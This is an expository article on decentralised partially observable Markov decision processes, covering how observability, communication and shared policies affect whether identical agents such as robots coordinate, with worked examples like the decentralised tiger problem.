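# Decentralised partially observable decision processes and the effect of observability on whether identical agents coordinate or diverge

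## What a decentralised partially observable decision process is

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of a team whose members share one goal but act separately, each on its own incomplete view of the world. Researchers in robotics, control and artificial intelligence use it to model planetary rovers, sensor networks, routers that forward packets, and groups of agents that learn to cooperate by trial and error. What each agent can observe, especially about its teammates, limits what the team can do together. When the agents are identical, such as two copies of one robot, their observations often determine whether they can take different roles.

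A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) extends two simpler models. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a single agent sees the exact state of its world, picks an action and collects a reward. The state then changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent gets only clues about the state, such as a noisy sensor reading. A Dec-POMDP has several agents, each with its own clues and actions, and they all share a single reward.

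### The parts of the model

An example with two identical robots and two sites, A and B, shows every part. Both robots start at a depot, and each chooses a site and goes there at every step for a fixed number of steps. In the *split* task, the team earns 1 if the robots are at different sites at the last step and 0 otherwise, as when two leaks each need a robot. In the *meet* task, the team earns 1 if they are at the same site at the last step and 0 otherwise. Each task has a blind version, in which a robot observes nothing about the other, and a sighted version, in which it observes whether the other is at the same site.

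Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, a textbook-style account, lists nine parts. With one change of letter they are $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$:

- $I$ is the finite set of agents, here robots 1 and 2.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state holds everything about the world that bears on what happens next and on the reward. Here it records where each robot stands and which step it is. A starting distribution $b_0$ gives the probability of each initial state; the robots start at the depot with certainty.
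- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, here "go to A" and "go to B". One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$, so the robots have four: AA, AB, BA and BB.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. The robots always arrive, so every entry is 0 or 1. A muddy road that sometimes held a robot back would put fractions there.
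- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, one number for the whole team. In the split task it is 1 if the state is a last-step state and the two actions differ, and 0 in every other case. In the meet task the two actions must match.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive. A blind robot has a single one, "nothing". A sighted robot has two, "together" and "apart".
- $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ is the observation function: the probability that the agents receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$, one component each, after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ has led to state $s'$. Two sighted robots at one site both observe "together", with probability 1.
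- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. Most problems need only one of the two. A task that ends can use $\gamma = 1$, as the robots do; a task without an end needs $\gamma < 1$ to keep the total finite.

The observation function covers all the agents jointly because their observations may be correlated. The sighted robots always receive the same word. At the other extreme, each agent's sensor errs independently. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2008) describes the standard small test problem of this kind, the decentralised tiger problem. Two agents stand before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. When both listen, each independently hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Both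 hear correctly about 72% of the time, and they hear opposite sides about one time in four, so their information can differ even though the agents are identical.

### One step, and what an agent has to go on

At each step, the world is in some state $s$, and all agents choose their actions at the same moment, forming the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The team receives the reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$. The observation function then produces a joint observation, but each agent receives only its own component. Each agent adds its latest action and observation to its memory before the next step.

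That memory is the agent's *local history*, $h_i = (a_{i,0}, o_{i,1}, a_{i,1}, o_{i,2}, \ldots)$, which is empty at the start. It leaves out the teammates' actions, which an agent learns only if its observations reveal them. It also leaves out the reward. Oliehoek et al. assume that agents do not see the reward, because it can carry information about the state, and all the information an agent has should appear in its observations. If the task gave a reward at every step, a blind robot that could see it would no longer be blind, because after each step it could infer from the reward whether the other robot was at its site.

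A *local policy* $\pi_i$ maps each local history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A *joint policy* $\pi$ is the collection of all the local policies. When the policies involve chance, the probability of a joint action is a product,

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the collection of all the local histories. Each agent, in other words, throws its own dice. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a common random signal, such as a shared seed, would allow joint behaviour that no such product can express. They exclude it, as the basic model does.

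Histories matter even in a problem this small. Some designers use policies based only on the latest observation, and Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. For example, a sighted robot that observes "apart" in the split task should stay where it is, but it can't tell which site that is from the observation alone. It has to remember its own last action.

The measure of a joint policy is its *expected return*, the average total reward over all the ways chance could fall:

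$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \;\middle|\; \pi, b_0\right].$$

One can compute it backwards from the last step. The value of being in state $s$ with joint history $\mathbf{h}$ is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

$$V^\pi(s,\mathbf{h}) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h}) \Big[ R(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\mathbf{a},s') \sum_{\mathbf{o}} O(\mathbf{a},s',\mathbf{o})\, V^\pi(s',\mathbf{h}\mathbf{a}\mathbf{o}) \Big],$$

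with value zero once the horizon has passed. The joint policy "robot 1 always goes to A, robot 2 always goes to B" has expected return 1 in the split task and 0 in the meet task.

Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding a joint policy with the highest expected return. Oliehoek and his co-authors prove that at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic, assuming each agent may have its own policy. A planner or training procedure can use the complete model to work out all the agents' policies together, but each agent must then act using only its local history. Amato traces this division, now called centralised training for decentralised execution, back to the earliest work on the model. A team can therefore agree on anything in advance, including "robot 1 takes A", provided that each robot can later tell whether it is robot 1.

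### How much the agents can observe

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, sort problems of this kind into four classes by what the observations reveal.

Under *individual observability*, each agent's own observation determines the state. The problem then reduces to a multi-agent MDP, which can be solved as an ordinary MDP with a single agent that picks joint actions. Each real agent then follows its own part of the resulting policy. Oliehoek and his co-authors add that the agents can fail to coordinate if they take their parts from different optimal policies. In the meet task, "both go to A" and "both go to B" are equally good, but if robot 1 follows one plan and robot 2 follows the other, they miss each other even though both can see everything.

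Under *collective observability*, the agents' combined observations determine the state, though no single agent need know it. A model with this property is called a decentralised MDP, or Dec-MDP. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, give an example close to the meet task. Two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible, and each knows its own coordinates but cannot see the other. Their coordinates together make up the entire state, but neither robot knows where to find its partner. A robot can sometimes infer something about its partner's position from its own. If it is on a square with room for only one robot, it knows that the other is somewhere else.

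*Collective partial observability* is the general case, in which even the agents' pooled observations may not determine the state. This is the full Dec-POMDP, and with one agent it reduces to a POMDP. The tiger problem is an example, since two agents who both heard the tiger on the left may both be wrong.

Under *non-observability*, the agents receive the same empty observation whatever happens, so they can only fix a plan in advance and carry it out. Engineers call this open-loop control. The blind robots are an example.

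These classes are easy to misread because they depend on how the problem is written down. Suppose the designer adds each blind robot's own site and the step number to its observation. The two observations together now determine the state, so the problem changes from non-observable to collectively observable, even though the robots have learned nothing, because both facts were already in their local histories. The sighted version also changes class. As written, it counts as the general case, because the observation "together" fits both AA and BB. With the same additions, each robot's observation determines the state, and the problem is individually observable. The definitions are based on a single observation, but a policy uses the entire history, so it is safer for a designer to ask what each agent can work out from its history.

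### Where the model came from, and how hard it is to solve

The Dec-POMDP descends from team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed in the 1950s and 1960s to study people who share one payoff but hold different information. As Pynadath and Tambe explain, the original team problem was a single decision in a static world, and each member's information was a deterministic function of the state. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined and named the version that unfolds over time and asked how hard it is to solve. They extended their answer with Robert Givan in a journal article of the same title (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002).

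The basic decision problem is whether any joint policy for a given Dec-POMDP reaches a target expected return. For two or more agents and a finite horizon, this problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. The solution here is a joint policy, which can be exponentially long because it lists an action for every history an agent might have. NEXP provably contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, so no efficient general algorithm for Dec-POMDPs exists. If, as most theorists believe, NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, the worst cases need more than exponential time. The comparable problem for a single agent is far easier. It is P-complete, and so solvable in polynomial time, when the agent sees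 the state, and PSPACE-complete when it does not, which in practice means roughly exponential time.

The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete, which is to decide whether tiles can cover an enormous board so that all neighbours are compatible. It converts any such puzzle into a Dec-POMDP in which the environment picks two squares at random, reveals one to each agent, and requires each to name a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the answers clash, for instance if the squares coincide but the tiles differ. The problem is hard because neither agent knows which square the other received, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both answer from one valid tiling of the whole board. Finding a perfect joint policy therefore amounts to solving the puzzle.

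The difficulty remains when the team's combined observations determine the state. The 2000 paper shows this for three agents by taking a hard two-agent problem and adding a third agent that sees the whole state but has only one action, which affects nothing. The team is now collectively observable, but its problem is as hard as before because the one agent that knows the state can neither act on it nor pass it on. The two-agent case stayed open until the 2002 article, whose longer construction makes the agents repeat their squares back bit by bit, without knowing which bit the environment will check. In both papers, the proof that the problem is in NEXP assumes a horizon shorter than the number of states. With an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

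Pynadath and Tambe worked out how the difficulty changes with observability, and with communication that is free, instant and reliable.

| What the agents observe | No communication | Free communication |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's observation determines the state | P-complete | P-complete |
| The combined observations determine the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| General partial observability | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
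| No observation | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Free messages let the team act in effect as a single agent, which is why the problems in the middle rows become so much easier. In the column without communication, the bottom row is also easier than the two above it, because a team without sensors has far fewer policies to choose among, but Pynadath and Tambe expect its best return to be lower as well.

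These are worst-case results. Goldman and Zilberstein identify restricted classes of the problem, some of which can be solved in polynomial time. For their robots on a grid, they prove that each robot needs to remember only its current position and the time. The problem of two robots and two sites is small enough to solve by hand.

### Identical agents, one policy, different behaviour

Three ideas about these teams are easy to confuse. *Identical agents* have the same body, abilities and reward. A *shared policy* is one policy, in practice usually one neural network, that the designer chooses to have every agent use; the literature also calls this parameter sharing. *Behavioural diversity* means that the agents in fact act differently, which one can find out only by watching them.

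The robots can have the same policy or different policies, and in either case they can behave alike or differently. If both follow "always go to A", they share a policy and behave alike. If both follow "toss a fair coin at each step", they still share a policy, but half the time they end up at different sites. If robot 1 always goes to A and robot 2 always goes to B, both their policies and their behaviour differ. People tend to miss the remaining case, in which different policies produce the same behaviour. Suppose robot 1 always goes to A, while a sighted robot 2 starts at A, stays there as long as it observes "together", and switches to B once it observes "apart". Robot 1 never leaves A, so robot 2 never observes "apart" and the two behave identically. The difference between their policies would show only if they had different partners.

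Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways in which agents can differ through their environment (in what they observe, how the world affects them, how they affect the world, and their rewards) from differences in policy. Two agents differ in policy if their action probabilities differ at any observation. By that definition, the two robots have different policies even though both sit at A, and the two coin-tossers have the same policy even though they often diverge.

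Two agents that share a reward are not necessarily identical. Wang and Lawry give a one-step example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and the team's reward is the first agent's choice, so both receive the same payoff but only the first can influence it. Comparing agents component by component can also make identical agents look different. Hu and colleagues count two agents as different in observation if they would observe different things in some state. Taken literally, this definition makes the robots on Goldman and Zilberstein's grid different in kind as soon as they stand on different squares, since each sees its own coordinates.

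Wang and Lawry avoid this by testing whether the agents can be exchanged. The test uses a relabelling that swaps the agents and relabels the states, actions and observations to match. Two agents are of the same type if some such relabelling leaves the value of every joint policy unchanged when the policy is relabelled in the same way. The robots on the grid pass because swapping their names and their positions in the state leaves the problem unchanged. Robots 1 and 2 in the split and meet tasks also pass, blind or sighted. The test covers every joint policy, so it does not depend on which one the team uses. If training leaves one robot always at A and the other always at B, they are still identical agents, even though their policies differ.

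## Working out which joint policies the observations allow

The exchange test for identical agents covers every joint policy a problem allows. The observations determine which policies these are, because an agent can vary its actions only with what its own history contains. Blind robots can only follow a timetable, while sighted robots can also react to each other. A designer can work out this set of policies before training and, in small problems, can also find the best return that any of them achieves.

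### Private dice and shared signals

Each agent chooses its action using only its own history and its own random draws, so given both histories, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities. Suppose the blind robots should end at AB half the time and at BA the other half, so that an intruder cannot predict which robot guards which site. Let robot 1 go to A with probability $p$ and robot 2 with probability $q$. The robots must never both be at A, so $pq=0$, and either $p$ or $q$ is zero. If $p=0$, AB never happens, and if $q=0$, BA never happens, so the robots cannot produce this behaviour by randomising independently.

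One coin that both robots can see does produce it. Robot 1 goes to A on heads and B on tails, and robot 2 does the opposite. If $z$ is the result of the toss and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the robots' local histories, the joint behaviour becomes

$$P(a_1,a_2\mid h_1,h_2)=\sum_z P(z)\,\pi_1(a_1\mid h_1,z)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid h_2,z).$$

The basic model can include such a coin. Its observation function specifies the joint distribution of all the agents' observations, so the designer can add the same random bit to both agents' observations. The product formula still holds because the bit is part of both histories.

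A coin toss that all agents can see widens the range of joint behaviour but does not raise the best expected return. The team follows an ordinary joint policy for each result of the toss, so its expected return is an average of those policies' returns and cannot exceed the largest of them. Oliehoek and colleagues use the same argument to prove that some deterministic joint policy is optimal. Agents that randomise as they act could make all their random choices in advance, which amounts to picking a deterministic joint policy at random, and the best policy they could pick does at least as well as the average. This proof requires that each agent may have its own policy. If all agents must use the same policy, letting each one randomise independently can raise the best return.

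### Counting the policies in the tiger problem

In the decentralised tiger problem, each agent has three actions (listen, open left, open right) and two possible observations (tiger heard on the left or on the right). A deterministic policy needs one action for each sequence of sounds, since an agent can work out its own past actions from the policy and the sounds. With a horizon of three steps, there is one empty sequence before the first action, two sequences before the second and four before the third. These seven sequences give $3^7 = 2{,}187$ deterministic policies per agent.

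The number of possible joint policies depends on what the agents observe. A blind agent has only three situations, one per step. If the agents pool their sounds, each step produces one of four pairs of sounds, which gives $1+4+16=21$ situations, with nine joint actions to choose from in each. A team whose members learn each other's sounds one step late falls between these two cases.

| Each agent acts on | Situations | Policies per agent | Joint policies | Best return |
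|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step number only | 3 | 27 | 729 | −6 |
| Its own sounds | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 | 5.19 |
| Its own sounds, and its teammate's one step late | 11 | 177,147 | about 31 billion | 8.8 |
| All sounds at once | 21 | about 10 billion | $9^{21}\approx 10^{20}$ | 13.0 |

An unpooled team can carry out a pooled policy only if each agent's action depends only on that agent's own sounds. For example, it cannot carry out "both open the right door if all four sounds came from the left", because neither agent knows the other's two sounds.

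*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) lists the usual rewards, which determine the returns, in an appendix. The team gets −2 when both agents listen, 20 when both open the treasure door, −50 when both open the tiger's door and −100 when they open different doors. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the team gets 9 for the treasure and −101 for the tiger. Oliehoek and his co-authors give 5.1908 as the optimal return when each agent acts only on its own sounds. The team achieves this if each agent listens twice, then opens the other door if both sounds came from the same one, and listens again if they didn't.

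One can check this by hand. With 85% accuracy, an agent hears the tiger correctly twice with probability 0.7225 and wrongly twice with probability 0.0225, and its sounds conflict with probability 0.255. The expected reward at the last step is therefore

$$20(0.7225)^2-50(0.0225)^2-200(0.7225)(0.0225)+18(0.7225)(0.255)-202(0.0225)(0.255)-2(0.255)^2\approx 9.19,$$

and the two rounds of listening cost 4. A longer horizon does not always help. At four steps the optimum falls to 4.8028, because the agents have to act at every step. A third round of listening costs 2 and raises the expected reward at the last step only from 9.19 to 10.80.

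With pooled sounds, the best plan is to listen twice, act on the majority of the four sounds, and listen again if they split two against two. Pooling gives the team better evidence and keeps its members from acting on different conclusions, the mistake that carries the penalties of 100 and 101. With a one-step delay, the agents listen a second time only because they are waiting for each other's first sounds. They then open a door if those two sounds agreed.

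Oliehoek and his co-authors prove that in every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP, the best return when agents act on their own observations is at most the best return with a one-step delay in sharing them, which is at most the best return with pooled observations. The best return of a team that sees the true state from the second step on is above all three, and is 38 in the three-step tiger problem.

A planner can also use these upper bounds to shorten its search. They take less computation than the optimum, and the planner can discard any partial plan whose bound is below the value of a plan it has already found. On the four-step tiger problem, Oliehoek's team needed five days of computing to run the search with the visible-state bound and 53 minutes with the one-step-delay bound.

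### Why better observations cannot lower the best return

The ordering in the table is an instance of a general result with a short proof. Take two versions of a problem that differ only in their observations, and let $O$ be the old observation function and $\tilde O$ the new one. Suppose each agent $i$ has a recovery rule $f_i$ that turns its new observation into its old one. Precisely, passing the new joint observation through the rules must reproduce the old probabilities:

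$$O(\mathbf a,s',\mathbf o)=\sum_{\tilde{\mathbf o}:\,f(\tilde{\mathbf o})=\mathbf o}\tilde O(\mathbf a,s',\tilde{\mathbf o}).$$

Then the best return in the new version is at least as high as in the old one.

To prove it, take any joint policy $\pi$ for the old version. In the new version, let each agent apply its rule to every observation in its history and then act as $\pi_i$ prescribes for the translated history:

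$$\tilde\pi_i(a_i\mid\tilde h_i)=\pi_i\big(a_i\mid f_i(\tilde h_i)\big).$$

The team now behaves exactly as before. Both versions start with the same distribution over states and with empty histories. Suppose that at some step the state and the translated histories have the same joint distribution in both versions. The actions depend only on the translated histories, so their probabilities match too. The transition function is the same, so the next state also matches, and by the condition on the rules, so does the next translated observation. The two versions therefore match at every step. Rewards depend only on states and actions, so the expected return is the same. Every old joint policy thus has an equally good counterpart in the new version, so the best new policy is at least as good as the best old one.

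The sighted robots can ignore what they see and act on the same observation as the blind robots, so sight cannot lower their best return. The same is true of any extra input that an agent is free to ignore. Adding a blind robot's own site and the step number to its observation does not change the best return, because the robot can already work out both from its history.

The old observation can also be a noisy version of the new one. An agent that knows which side the tiger is on can simulate listening with 85% accuracy by using a private random draw. If the old noise misled both agents together, as an echo in the hallway might, they would need a shared random draw to simulate it. Sharing a random draw does not raise the best return, so the best return with the new observations is still at least as high as with the old ones.

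*Signaling and Mediation in Games with Common Interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) shows that, for one-shot decisions, the condition is also necessary. If players cannot imitate a second set of signals from their own, using private and shared randomness but no messages, then the second set does better in some common-interest game. Players with a sensor that shows the state usually cannot imitate one that shows teammates, or the reverse, so which sensor is more useful depends on the task.

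### Where the ordering stops

The proof shows only that the old policies stay available. This is enough to show that better information can't hurt the team, because the agents share a reward and none has a reason to abandon a policy that serves the team. With separate rewards, better information can hurt everyone. Suppose two farmers know that frost will ruin one of their fields, each equally likely, and plan to sign an agreement to share whatever survives. If they learn from a forecast which field will be ruined before they sign, the farmer whose field is safe will refuse, and both lose the insurance they wanted.

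A shared policy adds another condition, because $\tilde\pi$ is the same for all agents only if they have the same recovery rule. Suppose one of the two sites, A or B, has a leak, each equally likely, and the team earns 1 if both robots go to it in a single step. If both robots observe the leaking site, a shared policy can earn 1. Now suppose robot 2's sensor is miswired so that it reports A for B and B for A. Two separate policies could still earn 1, because robot 2's policy could reverse the reports. A shared policy must respond to the report "A" in the same way on both robots, although the report is correct only for robot 1. If the policy sends a robot to A with probability $p$ after the report "A" and with probability $q$ after "B", its return is $\tfrac12\left[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\right]$, which is at most one half, even though each robot's report still determines which site is leaking.

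The ordering also compares optimal policies, which training may not find. Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026), in *MEAL*, tested this with Overcooked, a game in which agents put onins in pots and deliver soup in a kitchen. In the standard game each agent observes the whole kitchen. In their partially observed variant it sees only a window around itself, from two by three tiles in the smallest kitchens to three by five in the largest. Because the window shows only part of the full view, the ordering implies that the partially observed team cannot have a higher optimum than the fully observed team.

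Teams trained on sequences of 20 kitchens with three learning algorithms. When the agents used a plain fully connected network, the restricted view lowered the number of soups they delivered under all three. A convolutional network, which is built to pick up local spatial patterns, recovered most of the loss. On the middle difficulty level, teams using this network often delivered more soup with the restricted view than with the full view.

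This is weaker evidence against full observation than it may appear, because the fully observed teams kept the plain network, so the comparison changes both the view and the network. In a separate test on the smallest fully visible kitchens, the convolutional network lowered the scores of two of the three methods that Tomilin's team tried. The experiment shows that the choice of network can matter as much to what a team learns as the choice of observations. If the score drops after a designer adds a sensor, it makes sense to check the training before blaming the sensor.

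### Seeing the state, seeing a teammate and receiving messages

An agent can get extra information from a better view of the world, a view of its teammates, or a message about what they have observed. Pynadath and Tambe's observation function covers both sensor readings and the visible actions of others, such as the movement of another helicopter. They model messages separately, as actions that change what teammates believe but not the world itself.

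In the tiger problem, perfect hearing would raise the best three-step return from 5.19 to 16, because the agents could listen once, open the right door together and listen again. A radio that shares all sounds would raise it from 5.19 to 13.0. A camera that shows each agent what the other is doing would not raise it, because under the best plan both agents listen for the first two steps whatever they hear, so watching a teammate listen reveals nothing about the tiger. Opening a door early cannot serve as a signal either, because it puts the tiger behind a random door again, and earlier sounds no longer indicate where it is.

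Seeing a teammate also does not raise the best return in the basic split and meet tasks, because blind robots with their own policies can already get 1 in both by agreeing on sites beforehand. Sight helps when chance can upset the plan. Suppose that in the split task robot 1's compass fails one time in five, and that a failed compass takes it at every step to the site it did not choose. The best return for blind robots is then 0.8. Sighted robots can get 1 if at least one step is left to react, because robot 2 can start at B and move to A if it observes "together".

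If agents can exchange messages instantly, reliably and without penalty, the team can do anything it could do by pooling its observations. One optimal way to use the messages is for each agent to report every observation. Agents can also learn to use messages to divide up roles, but that concerns how they come to differ rather than how much they know.

### When an action is itself a message

An agent that sees a teammate's action may learn what the teammate saw. In the leak example, robot 1 now sees which site is leaking, while robot 2 sees only where robot 1 is. With one step, robot 2 has to guess, and the team earns one half. With two steps, robot 1 goes straight to the leak, robot 2 follows it, and the team earns 1. Al-Husseini and his co-authors call this implicit communication, to distinguish it from messages sent over a channel.

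In the leak task, robot 1 can signal without choosing a worse action, because it should go to the leak anyway. In general, an agent may do better by choosing an action that is worse in itself but easier for its teammate to interpret. Hans Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) gives the standard example, in which two controllers act on a single number.

$x_0$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Controller 1 sees it exactly and shifts it by $u_1$ to $x_1=x_0+u_1$, at a cost of $k^2u_1^2$. Controller 2 sees $x_1$ through noise with standard deviation 1 and chooses $u_2$, at a cost of $(x_1-u_2)^2$. The dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normal. Under these conditions, the best rule for a single controller that remembers everything is always linear, meaning that its action is proportional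 to its estimate of the state.

Witsenhausen showed that this fails with two controllers. With $k=0.2$ and $\sigma=5$, the best pair of linear rules has an average cost of about 0.96. If controller 1 instead moves every positive number to $+5$ and every negative number to $-5$, its own average cost is 0.40. Its action also encodes the number's sign in the state, and controller 2 can tell $+5$ from $-5$ through the noise almost without error, so the total stays at about 0.40.

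Signalling is one reason planning for such teams is difficult. An agent's best action depends on how its teammate will interpret it, and the best interpretation depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Signalling also limits the use of pooled observations as a guide to planning. As Oliehoek and colleagues point out, a pooled planner assumes that every agent already knows everything the team has seen, so it assigns no value to informing a teammate through an action. In a team without a radio, an action that does so might be the best one available.

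### Planning from what every agent knows

Agents that have some information in common can plan more easily, even if they also have private information. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) uses this to turn a team problem into a problem for one planner. It divides each agent's information into a common part, which every agent has, and a private part. An imagined coordinator sees only the common part and gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule for choosing an action from its private information. No real coordinator is needed, because every agent has the common information and can work out all the prescriptions itself, provided the agents have agreed beforehand on how to settle ties.

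Their introductory example has two agents that each choose 0 or 1 once. Both see a common bit, and each also sees a private bit. An agent's strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits it can see, so there are 16 strategies per agent and 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common bit separately, because the best actions after a 0 don't depend on what the agents do after a 1. For each value, each agent has four possible rules for choosing an action from its private bit, which gives 16 pairs of rules, so the coordinator compares only $16+16=32$ pairs.

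When decisions span many steps, the coordinator's problem is an ordinary single-agent POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the world's state and the agents' private information, and its actions are the prescriptions. Standard methods find the optimum by working backwards from the last step. The overview *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) links earlier versions of the idea to particular patterns of sharing, such as agents exchanging what they know after a delay or at fixed intervals.

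The method helps more when the agents share more information. At the third step of the tiger problem, an agent that has shared nothing has one of four private histories, which gives 81 possible prescriptions per agent and 6,561 pairs. If teammates' sounds arrive one step late, only the latest sound is private, so there are nine prescriptions per agent and 81 pairs for each common history. If all sounds are common, a prescription is simply an action, and there are nine pairs. The method helps little when the agents share nothing, because the coordinator receives no information and has to choose every prescription in advance.

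Nayyar and his co-authors contrast this with a popular shortcut, improving one agent's policy at a time while keeping the others fixed. The procedure stops when no agent can improve the result by changing only its own policy, and the joint policy it reaches may be far from the best. Suppose that meeting at A earns a reward of 0.5 and meeting at B earns 1. If both robots go to A, neither gains by moving to B alone, so the procedure leaves them at A.

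### Teams that can pool information only sometimes

Many real teams can pool their information only some of the time, because radios go out of range or are jammed. Al-Husseini and colleagues model this with a semi-decentralised POMDP, which adds to the Dec-POMDP a probability distribution over how long each agent must wait before it can next share information. When an agent's waiting time is zero, it writes its history on a common blackboard and reads what the others in contact have written. At other times it has only its own history and whatever it has already read. The waiting times can depend on the state and the agents' actions, so a team can choose to go where it will have a connection. In earlier models with costly, delayed or unreliable messages, the agents' actions in the world did not affect the channel.

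Al-Husseini and his co-authors prove that the new model is equivalent to the Dec-POMDP and just as hard to solve, since a designer can always write the radio link into the states and observations. They contribute a compact way to describe such problems and a search algorithm that finds exact optima in small ones. They compare teams that never pool, pool only under certain conditions, or always pool.

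| Task (steps) | When the middle team can pool | Never | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (8) | 75% of the time when both listen | 12.2 | 27.2 | 47.7 |
| Firefighting (5) | When both are at the same house | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Pushing boxes (4) | When both are on marked squares | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Medical evacuation (7) | When one vehicle has arrived and the other is one square away | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |
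| Mars rovers (6) | When both are near an undrilled drilling site | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Mars rovers (6) | When both are near an unsurveyed survey site | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |

The paper's appendix gives the hearing accuracy in the tiger task as 75%, but the pooled value of 47.7 is the optimum for the usual 85%, so the results were evidently computed with 85%.

The value of pooling observations varies widely between tasks. Pooling almost quadruples the tiger team's return but barely changes the firefighters'. The medical team, an aircraft and a ship that must pick up and deliver a patient together, gets about 96% of the fully pooled return by communicating briefly just before each handover.

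The two Mars rows differ only in where the rovers can talk. Some sites on the map need both rovers to drill at the same moment, while a single rover can survey the others. A link at the drilling sites is worth almost as much as a permanent one, while a link at the survey sites is worth nothing over six steps. This is probably because the rovers need each other's information most where they have to act together. The problems have only two agents and at most a few hundred states, so the gains may differ in size for larger teams. A designer can still make the same comparison for those teams by computing the best return with no pooling and with full pooling. If the two returns are close, as they are for the firefighters, no communication scheme can improve the team much.

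## Working out what agents with one shared policy can do

Identical agents often run a single policy, so the designer trains one network instead of one per agent, and every agent's experience improves it. However, sharing a policy rules out every joint policy that needs agents to follow different rules. This doesn't always lower the team's reward. In the three-step tiger problem, the best plan already gives both agents the same rule, so a shared policy does as well as separate ones. The agents still act differently at times because they hear different sounds. The split task for blind robots is harder for a shared policy because the robots have no differing observations to act on.

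### Equal histories give equal action probabilities

Under a shared policy $\pi$, the probability of a joint action is $\prod_i \pi(a_i \mid h_i)$. The agents' action distributions can differ only through their local histories $h_i$, so two agents with the same history $h$ draw their actions from the same distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid h)$.

Agents that share a deterministic policy act identically until the first step at which their observations differ. They all start with an empty history. If two agents have the same history $h$ at some step, they choose the same action $a$, and if they then receive the same observation $o$, their new histories $(h,a,o)$ are also equal.

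A randomised policy gives agents with equal histories equal action probabilities, but each agent draws its own action, so their actions can differ. Their histories then differ too, since each agent remembers what it did, and the shared policy can give them different action probabilities. This helps only if the agents can find out that their draws differed.

### The two robots without sight of each other

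A blind robot observes "nothing" at every step, so robots that share a deterministic policy always go to the same site. This earns 0 in the split task and 1 in the meet task.

Suppose instead that the shared policy is randomised. Nothing a blind robot observes depends on the other robot, so its actions depend only on its own draws. The two final actions are independent, and both have the same probability $p$ of being "go to A". The expected returns are

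$$V_{\text{split}} = 2p(1-p) \le \tfrac12, \qquad V_{\text{meet}} = p^2+(1-p)^2 = 1-V_{\text{split}}.$$

A longer horizon does not help, because $p$ is the probability at the last step, however the policy produces it.

| Best return for blind robots | Split | Meet |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 1 | 1 |
| Shared deterministic policy | 0 | 1 |
| Shared policy that may randomise | 1/2 | 1 |

The split column shows why the proof that some deterministic joint policy is optimal requires separate policies. If robot 1 goes to A with probability $p$ and robot 2 with probability $q$, the split return is $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. For any fixed $q$ this is linear in $p$, so either $p=0$ or $p=1$ is optimal. Under a shared policy, $q=p$ and the return is $2p(1-p)$, which has its maximum of one half at $p=1/2$. Robots that can see each other can exceed one half, because they can randomise again whenever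 they observe "together".

### Why messages alone do not help

Computer scientists met the same obstacle in networks of processors. In leader election, exactly one processor in a group must end up declaring itself the leader. In 1980 Dana Angluin studied this problem for processors that exchange messages with their neighbours. According to *Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes by Aspnes, she showed that processors in a ring cannot elect a leader if they start without distinct identities.

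The proof is the equal-history argument with messages in place of observations. All the processors run the same deterministic program and start in the same state. In each round they send the same messages, so they receive the same messages and move to the same new state. If one ever declares itself the leader, they all do so in the same round.

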